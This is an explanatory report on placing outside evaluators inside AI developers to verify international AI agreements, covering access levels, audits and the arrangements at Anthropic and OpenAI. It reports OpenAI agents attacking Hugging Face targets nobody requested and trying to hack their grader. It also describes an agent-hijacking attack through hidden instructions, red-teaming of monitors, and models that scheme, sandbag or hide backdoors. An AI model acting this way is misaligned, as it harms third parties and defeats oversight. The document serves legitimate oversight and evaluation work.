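# Outside evaluators inside AI companies as a way to verify international AI agreements

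## What verifying an AI agreement requires

International AI agreements are commitments between states about how they develop advanced artificial intelligence, how fast, or with what safeguards. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Only a few companies or state bodies train such models. These developers include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A state that limits its own developers gives up speed, and it has little reason to do so unless it can find out whether its rivals hold their developers to the same limits. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement.

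One proposal is to place outside evaluators inside AI developers. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer, on its systems, for weeks or longer. In the fullest version, they have employee-level access, which means roughly the same access to internal tools, documents, models and staff as the developer's own risk assessment team. Anthropic and OpenAI began the first arrangements of this kind in autumn 2026, by private contract.

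How much verification can achieve depends on what tempts the parties to cheat. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models an AI race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one region of the model both players pause, and in another both race. In a third, called "Trust", both would rather pause but each fears that the other will take advantage if it does, so good evidence about the other side could change what both do. In the remaining region, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Verification would expose the sprint but would not remove the laggard's incentive to win.

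### From training run to release

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse certain requests. Throughout training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Staff usually use a promising checkpoint inside the company, to write code or run experiments, well before any public release. The public version often has extra safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons.

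An outside evaluator could inspect any of these stages. Before a run, they could examine the plans, chips and data. During the run, they could monitor the data centre's power draw and chip use, and test each checkpoint as it appears. When the company uses the model internally, they could check logs of what the model did and what the company's monitoring caught. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive, depending on need: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with the researchers responsible.

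Anyone with an account can test an AI product after its release, but only people the developer lets in can see the earlier stages, where serious incidents can happen. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the agents as attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he adds that similar, less severe incidents have occurred at his own company. An agreement that covered only released models would not cover such incidents.

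### Verification, evaluation, audit and enforcement

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) takes "verify" to mean that nations can detect non-compliance. It calls for warning signs that appear before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage and that are reliable enough to make detection very likely. It also assumes that the violator is actively trying to hide what it does.

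Evaluation is narrower than verification and usually friendlier. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others assess a company's safety protocols. Developers use the results to fix problems and test again before they decide whether to release the system. An audit compares a developer's records and practices with a standard, which the developer may have written itself. Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as a protest, a sanction or ending the agreement.

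Suppose two states agree not to release any model that can guide a novice through building a biological weapon. Testing a model for that ability is an evaluation. Checking whether the developer ran the required tests and acted on them is an audit. Verification includes both, and it must also establish that the evaluators tested the right model and that no other model went untested. If a state breaks the agreement, the response is a political decision in which the evaluators have no part.

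Inspectors need to check that a declaration is both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true. If a developer declares how much computing power a training run used, inspectors can compare the figure with the chip logs and electricity bills. A declaration is complete if it includes everything it is required to. If the developer accurately declares three training runs but omits a fourth in another building, the declaration is correct but incomplete. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to search for omitted items without a declared entry to guide them.

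The safety reports that companies publish voluntarily have the same weakness. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator embedded in a company can reduce this problem there, because someone with access to internal documents may find things that nobody planned to show. But that evaluator cannot see into a laboratory that the state never declared.

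### Clauses that an agreement might contain

No standard text exists, but five kinds of clause cover most of what governments and companies have discussed.

| Clause | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | No training run above a set number of operations without a licence | Chip counts, running times and power use at every site large enough to host such a run |
| Capability threshold | No release of a model that can perform a named dangerous task | Test results on the actual model, from evaluators who worked hard to draw out the most it can do |
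| Required safeguards | Filters against weapons requests; monitoring of agents in internal use | Attempts to defeat the safeguards, and records that they stay switched on |
| Limit on the pace of automated AI R&D (AI research done largely by AI systems) | A waiting period before a new model may help to build the next | Dated records of when the model was ready and when research staff or systems first used it |
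| Incident reporting | Notice to the other parties when an AI system acts outside its instructions | Internal monitoring logs and staff accounts, to set against the reports that the developer filed |

The compute limit is the easiest to express as a number. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the length of the run in seconds. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and run at 40 per cent of capacity, together they perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and need about 29 days to reach that total. Running 10,000 chips for a month takes a building, a cooling system and a great deal of electricity, all of which leave traces outside the company.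 But Wasil and colleagues warn that energy measurements may catch only large violations, and a developer could spread a run over several smaller sites.

Breaking a limit on the pace of AI development would leave far fewer traces. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" is SALT, the arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express article objects that SALT capped missiles, which a satellite can count. A data centre that trains its own successor model looks the same from outside as one that answers users' questions. The article also cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where nobody could detect them from a distance. That precedent suggests states would agree to limit only what they can detect.

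A waiting period avoids part of the difficulty because nobody has to measure a rate of progress. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next, and that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. A verifier needs two dates, but both are in the developer's own records. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a new model and what counts as improving the next one. For example, they would have to decide whether a checkpoint from halfway through training is a new model. Of the five clauses, this one probably depends most on people inside the company, whereas satellites and power meters can provide much of the evidence on compute.

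### Ten methods and the place of evaluators among them

Wasil and colleagues survey ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They sort the methods by whose cooperation each needs.

Five of the methods are national technical means, which a state can use without the suspect's consent. A state can look for the shape and heat of large computing sites with remote sensing, their power consumption with energy monitoring, shipments of chips with customs data, and the payments with financial intelligence. Whistleblowers can report what no instrument can detect. States have long used all of these in other fields. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check governments' reports on their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. Each method also has a known evasion. A state can put a data centre underground and pump the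 heat into a lake, place it beside a power plant, buy through shell companies, or use older chips.

Three of the methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require the suspected state to grant access. The other two depend on hardware rules that make chips report their location or send a notice when somebody uses them for an unauthorised purpose. Wasil and colleagues caution that some of the hardware methods still need research and that nobody yet knows how well they would work in practice. The two groups of methods also depend on each other. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they would probably need hardware that keeps a log to learn what the chips have been computing.

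Evaluator access is a form of inspection of AI developers, which in the survey consists of interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. An embedded evaluator would do all of this while staying at the company. Staying matters most for verifying the clauses on safeguards and pace, because a company can prepare for a visit more easily than it can keep up a pretence for months in front of someone who works there.

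Having evaluators stay inside a company might also strengthen the whistleblower method. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions that result from their information, and three of them shared 83 million dollars after the bank Merrill Lynch settled a case for 415 million in 2016. Rewards do little for an employee who cannot reach the authority, and a determined state could block contact. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews with staff. Evaluators who already work in the building could hold these without singling anyone out.

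Access this deep is intrusive, and Wasil and colleagues expect a state's tolerance for it to depend on how much the state distrusts its rivals and fears the technology. They hope to combine several imperfect methods so that each covers gaps in the others. The two violations they target correspond mainly to the first clause in the table. The other four clauses concern what a model can do and how a company uses it. For these, the outside methods offer much less, and verification depends mostly on developer inspections.

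### Where the present proposal comes from

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

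An open letter from employees of frontier AI companies had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The count had reached 1,224 when *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduced the text and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The letter contains no plan for verification, but some signatories considered the problem. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI commented that domestic transparency would not solve an international race and that states also needed the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

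Amodei, who had signed the letter, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He describes four levels of possible agreement with China: a ban on AI help with biological weapons, testing before release, limits on the rate of progress, and a full pause. He considers a full pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps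 to pace AI development*.

The evaluators' tasks in the essay are to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess both the alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend) and the processes that train them. Amodei calls this the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. The evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express) whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

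He is less definite about whom the evaluators would work for, and the passage describing this step doesn't name a body they would answer to. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes him as saying that they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", so the public is one audience. Other developers are another, since he expects voluntary standards among companies to work better with permanent evaluators in place. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors answer to a regulator, unlike evaluators under a private contract. Under none of these arrangements would the evaluators work for a foreign government, so a rival state would have to decide for itself whether to believe people invited in by the company they were inspecting.

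As of early December 2026, there appears to be no international agreement in force that gives evaluators such access. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but NPR describes its steps as voluntary, and it binds no other country. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far more modest than inspection. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, described an international slowdown as a deal still to be negotiated. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the deal is probably indispensable because making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer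 than the American lead over China.

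## Levels of access, from queries to employee status

Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like" access, but employees of the same AI company can see very different things. A researcher, for example, can open training logs that a receptionist can't. Arrangements are easier to compare if access is split into parts that a developer can grant or refuse separately.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) names three parts of access for evaluators testing a single model: the model itself, information about it, and time. Checking an agreement also requires computing resources, contact with staff, and permanence.

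The paper notes that evaluators who have three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Query limits can leave them with too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Access to staff helps because staff can explain what a document leaves out. Permanent access matters because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that these changes can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

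An evaluator who spends two years in a developer's office with an ordinary customer account and an invitation to the weekly staff meeting would hear when a new model arrived but learn little about what it can do. A second evaluator might come for three weeks, run any tests he likes on the model's unreleased weights, read the training logs and question the researchers. He would know that model far better, but he would know nothing about one the company started training a month after he left.

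The parts of an evaluator's access affect each other's value. A thousand pages of documentation are of little use to someone who has five days to read them. But one part can't fully replace another. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can only query the model would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers), even with the complete training data.

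### The ladder of access

Outside evaluations of leading models consisted mostly of queries when Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lets them examine some of those workings. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers material such as code, training data and internal test results. Its central argument is that queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot show that none exists, because a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all.

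*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum access evaluators need, because they show how the system behaves, work on any design, and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues claim. It is also a reason not to rely on paperwork to verify an agreement, since even a complete set of documents provides little evidence about the behaviour of a model that no outsider has run.

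The lowest level of access is querying the released product. Testers can learn whether it does something dangerous in response to the prompts they think to try, but they learn this only after release, and filters may hide what the underlying model can do. Some models may never be released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to reserve a growing number of their most capable systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

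Next, the developer can supply versions without safety filters. It can switch off the classifiers, programs that block certain inputs and outputs, and provide a "helpful-only" variant that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can then find out whether the model lacks an ability or only refuses to use it. They can also run the same requests with the filters on and off to measure how much protection the filters give. Both results matter for a capability threshold, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

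The third step lets evaluators read the chain of thought, the text that many models write while they work through a problem. This helps them work out why an attempt failed. One model may plan a workable attack but then refuse the request as harmful, while another can't work out how to begin, and both score zero. The text is imperfect evidence, though. Casper and colleagues caution that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

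Evaluators who are allowed to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, can look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. At about this level of access, a developer may also reveal log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read outputs would probably need thousands of attempts to see it, but an evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly.

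The fifth step gives evaluators access to a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. Evaluators can then calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use those calculations to find failures that no human tester would have guessed. Some of the most effective attacks on language models, for example, look like gibberish. Activations may also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to flatter users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has said he is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not doing this. Such methods are still immature, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the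 developer keeps private.

With training data, logs and code, evaluators can examine the developer as well as the model. They can check whether the test answers were in the training data and whether the company ran its own tests in the way it reported. They can also try to track where all of the company's computing power went, which Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. If declared training runs, experiments and serving customers account for only 80 per cent of the chips' capacity in a quarter, the other 20 per cent needs an explanation, which might be idle time, poor record-keeping or a hidden run. This is the first level of access at which evaluators can start to check whether a declaration is complete.

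The last step is access to internal messages, meetings and staff. Brundage and colleagues list approval emails, request tickets, board minutes, attendance at meetings and even casual conversations. Evaluators can use these to learn what people knew when they made a decision, and whether the written policy matches what they do. They can find out who wrote a document and under what pressure, which helps them judge how far to trust it. If an agreement requires a developer to wait before using a new model for research, old messages may show when researchers began using it.

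A developer need not grant the steps in this order. It could invite evaluators to meetings without giving them the weights, or hand over the weights without any records. Researchers also define the usual labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box when evaluators supply only their own data. Charnock and colleagues class the chain of thought as black-box, but it is grey-box in the glossary of Brundage and colleagues. An agreement would need to list each permission, because a promise of "grey-box access" would invite a dispute.

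### "Appropriate" access in the European Code

The European Union has a written standard for evaluator access in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Code covers general-purpose AI models whose capabilities pose large-scale risks to the public or the economy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

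The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. Developers that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess such models, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one or the developer can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

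The meaning of "appropriate" matters because the word recurs throughout the Code. The text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice, the lowest of these three standards, is what developers of the models covered by the Code accept as best, so it depends on a consensus among the companies that have to meet it.

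Charnock and colleagues try to make this concrete with three Access Levels, one for each standard:

- **AL1 (best practice)** consists of queries to the unreleased model, including checkpoints, unfiltered versions and the chain of thought. Evaluators also receive basic information about training data and safeguards, and the company's word on its internal results. The paper suggests this level for minor updates and low-risk models.
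- **AL2 (state of the art)** adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the responses of the safety filters and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. It suits models with significant gains in capability.
- **AL3 (more innovative)** adds activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports. It suits the largest jumps in capability, or cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

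All three levels require at least 20 business days, which the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 requires more. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so their evaluations were too short to meet even the lowest level.

The mapping is open to challenge. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives activations as an example of adequate access, yet Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to them for AL3, so a strict reader could argue that the Code's minimum is higher than AL1. Charnock and colleagues concede that the Code allows more than one interpretation and that they had only public information about current practice. Their levels also stop short of employee status. None includes internal messages, meetings or interviews with staff, because the paper covers what a model can do and not how its developer behaves.

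### Rigour against security

With deeper access, evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities and have more chances to discover that an alarming result was a mistake. They also have more to leak. Charnock and colleagues explain that log-probabilities may let an evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design. Leaked notes on how to get past a filter would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered version of the model to carry out a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising evaluators also takes up staff time and may delay a release.

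Fairly ordinary security measures can reduce the risk of leaks. Evaluators can run their analyses on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. The developer can give them accounts that expire, limit each person to the information they need, or have them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors may pose less risk than staff, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

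Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. That seems plausible for domestic evaluators, although the case rests largely on practice in other industries. The legal safeguards in both papers deter leaks by people who fear a lawsuit or the end of their career. An inspector from a rival state might be rewarded for leaking, so the right balance between rigour and security could be quite different under a treaty.

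### One claim at three levels of access

Suppose an agreement forbids releasing any model that can break into a well-protected company network without human help, and a developer says its new model cannot do this.

At the lowest level, evaluators have three weeks with the public product. They make 300 attempts to get it to carry out a break-in, and all fail. By a common statistical rule, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which here is 1 per cent. But if the filters blocked 260 of the attempts, only 40 tested the model's ability, and the limit rises to between 7 and 8 per cent. Even at a success rate of one in a thousand, an attacker who ran the model 10,000 times would expect ten break-ins, and 300 unblocked attempts would all fail about three times in four. The evaluators can report that they found no evidence that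 the product can carry out a break-in, but they can't say much about the model underneath.

With AL2 access, the evaluators have a month with an unfiltered version of the model, can read its chain of thought and may fine-tune it. They train it on records of successful break-ins and give it professional tools. This is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Another 300 attempts fail, and the chain of thought shows that the model appears to be trying hard and getting stuck at the same point. The European Code requires developers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. If the evaluators have matched those skills, they can report that a criminal group of similar skill would probably fail with this version.

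At the third level, evaluators also have access to the weights, the training logs and the staff. They search the model's activations for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, compare their results with the developer's, and check the logs for a stronger version. They also ask the people who built the model whether anyone has seen it succeed at the task. If all the evidence agrees, the evaluators can report that, on a certain date, they knew of no way to make the developer's strongest known model do the task and found no sign that the developer did.

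"Cannot" is still a stronger claim than this, because somebody may invent a better method next month. A single confirmed success, however, would refute the developer's claim even at the lowest level of access. The parties could make the clause easier to apply by specifying the access, elicitation effort and number of attempts, as well as a date after which the evaluators must test again.

### Assurance levels and "treaty-grade" verification

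Brundage and colleagues consider the same problem from the viewpoint of a reader deciding how far to believe the report. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several of them work at organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they have some interest in demand for such assessments. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Possible cost |
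|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Negligence; results that the company picked because they looked good | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
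| AAL-3, high | Years; all models and training data, safety-related messages, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

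The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on formal statements by the company's staff that certain facts are true. By AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

An embedded evaluator who kept employee-level access for years would have much of what AAL-3 requires, but AAL-3 also requires that the funding come from someone other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues write that when the stakes are very high, a very sceptical party, one who expects the company to use any opportunity to deceive, would refuse to rely on even a full AAL-3 audit. A state that verifies a rival's compliance has to make roughly that assumption.

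AAL-4 is meant for this situation. The paper calls it "treaty-grade", meaning that its conclusions hold even if the audited party takes every chance to cheat, and suggests that verifying cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards may eventually require it. Auditors at AAL-3 can already examine anything they like, so AAL-4 mostly adds evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty. Chips would sign statements about the code they are running. Auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and separate teams would check the same facts independently. Employees could earn bounties for revealing hidden computing power.

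In January 2026 the authors judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Governments would probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits to make them legitimate and to give auditors access to classified information. The audit teams might need security-cleared members from several countries.

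## How Anthropic, OpenAI and governments have arranged access

Outside testing of frontier models started informally. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested it for dangerous abilities. The testers had no access to the final version or to fine-tuning, and OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that a reliable judgement would need both. The team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots. It did this work under confidentiality agreements, and neither company had promised it lasting access. In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with both companies. By November 2025, OpenAI was using outsiders to run their own evaluations of risky capabilities, review its testing methods, and try its models on tasks from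 their own fields.

Evaluators then began to examine the companies as well as the models. METR's *Featured Research* lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 onwards, and a March 2026 exercise that attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Amodei promised employee-like access for embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The White House accord followed on 29 September.

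### Government testing agreements

OpenAI has had voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work up to September 2025. By then, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the abilities of OpenAI's models in areas that matter to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI also worked with government experts to attack its safeguards against biological misuse to find weak points.

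In July 2025, under such an agreement, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave the team early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought they were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let the attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

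The government testers in these examples study products and safeguards. They don't read a developer's internal messages or check when its researchers started using a new model, so their work would help verify a capability threshold much more than a limit on pace. A rival state would also have reason to distrust the results, because CAISI is part of the US government and tests US developers, and OpenAI presents the agreements as cooperation with "allied governments".

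The work of government and private evaluators overlaps. METR partners with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### The evaluator clause in the White House Accord

The accord commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses their safety practices. NPR lists executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and the chipmaker NVIDIA as signatories. They also pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, but the companies are to do that monitoring themselves.

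The wording NPR quotes would allow either a consultancy that reads policy documents for two weeks a year or a team with desks in the building. Because the clause concerns practices, a company could also argue that its auditor never needs to run a model. Each company therefore decides how much access an evaluator needs, and Anthropic and OpenAI have decided differently.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In May 2026, for example, METR (2026)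 published a critical review of one report's section on automated AI R&D. Evaluators who work in the company's office can start from their own questions instead of from a text the company has written.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, because outsiders can only request documents they have heard of, and staff who treat them as colleagues may mention others.

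Customer data, legally privileged communications and the models' architecture (the design of the network) stay off limits. Clubic explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an investigation needs them.

Each exclusion could matter to a treaty. Without customer data, the evaluators can't see for themselves how outsiders misuse a model. Privilege could cover a lawyer's advice on whether the company has to report an incident, though not the incident itself. The architecture matters for limits on training compute. Inspectors can estimate compute from the number of chips and their running time, then check the result against a second estimate, which is six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training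 data. A model with 10<sup>12</sup> weights and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In many recent designs, however, only some of the weights are active for each token, so evaluators need to know the architecture to make the second estimate. Without it, they could still count chips and hours, but they would lose an independent check on the total.

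The METR team must also keep Anthropic's secrets from the rest of METR. Binding agreements cover its members, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. METR already had similar rules: the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February has six levels, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. But the six team members can't show their evidence to colleagues outside the team, so they have fewer chances to catch their own mistakes.

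Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. An evaluator in the first tier investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can demand redactions. Neither Reuters nor Infobae names an evaluator in this tier. The third and highest tier adds employee-level access, with similar publication rights, and METR is the only organisation in it.

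Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The partnership would cover evaluating models, attacking them, and testing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

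According to Infobae, Anthropic itself sets four conditions for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, which includes noticing when a model only pretends to be aligned; financial and operational independence; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. First-tier evaluators don't have that freedom. Anthropic has to approve the publication of SecureBio's reports, but not METR's.

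METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into "narrow", predefined categories. These seem to cover information that would help malicious actors and commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training, because Anthropic gives those reasons for keeping some safety information private. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what it had to remove. According to a later version of the Reuters report, METR has promised that its own report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

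Suppose the team discovered that Anthropic's researchers had started using a new model on the ninth day of the 14-day wait. This would be a finding about the company's practices, so METR could publish it against Anthropic's wishes. If the report also explained how the researchers had used the model to improve the training of the next one, Anthropic might be able to insist on removing that part. METR could object in public. Readers would then know that a breach had occurred and that the two organisations disagreed about a redaction, but they could not judge whether the redaction was justified.

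Anthropic can probably also end the arrangement. After Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The terms Anthropic announced a month later protect what METR may publish, but they rest on the same voluntary commitment. Like Amodei, the company cites bank supervision as a precedent, although a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and the company admits that the comparison is imperfect.

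### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments. Each organisation has its own task and terms. OpenAI was under considerable pressure at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

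**Apollo Research**, which studies scheming (when an AI model covertly works against its developers), has the most detailed agreement of the four. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in total. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 working days on site between them.

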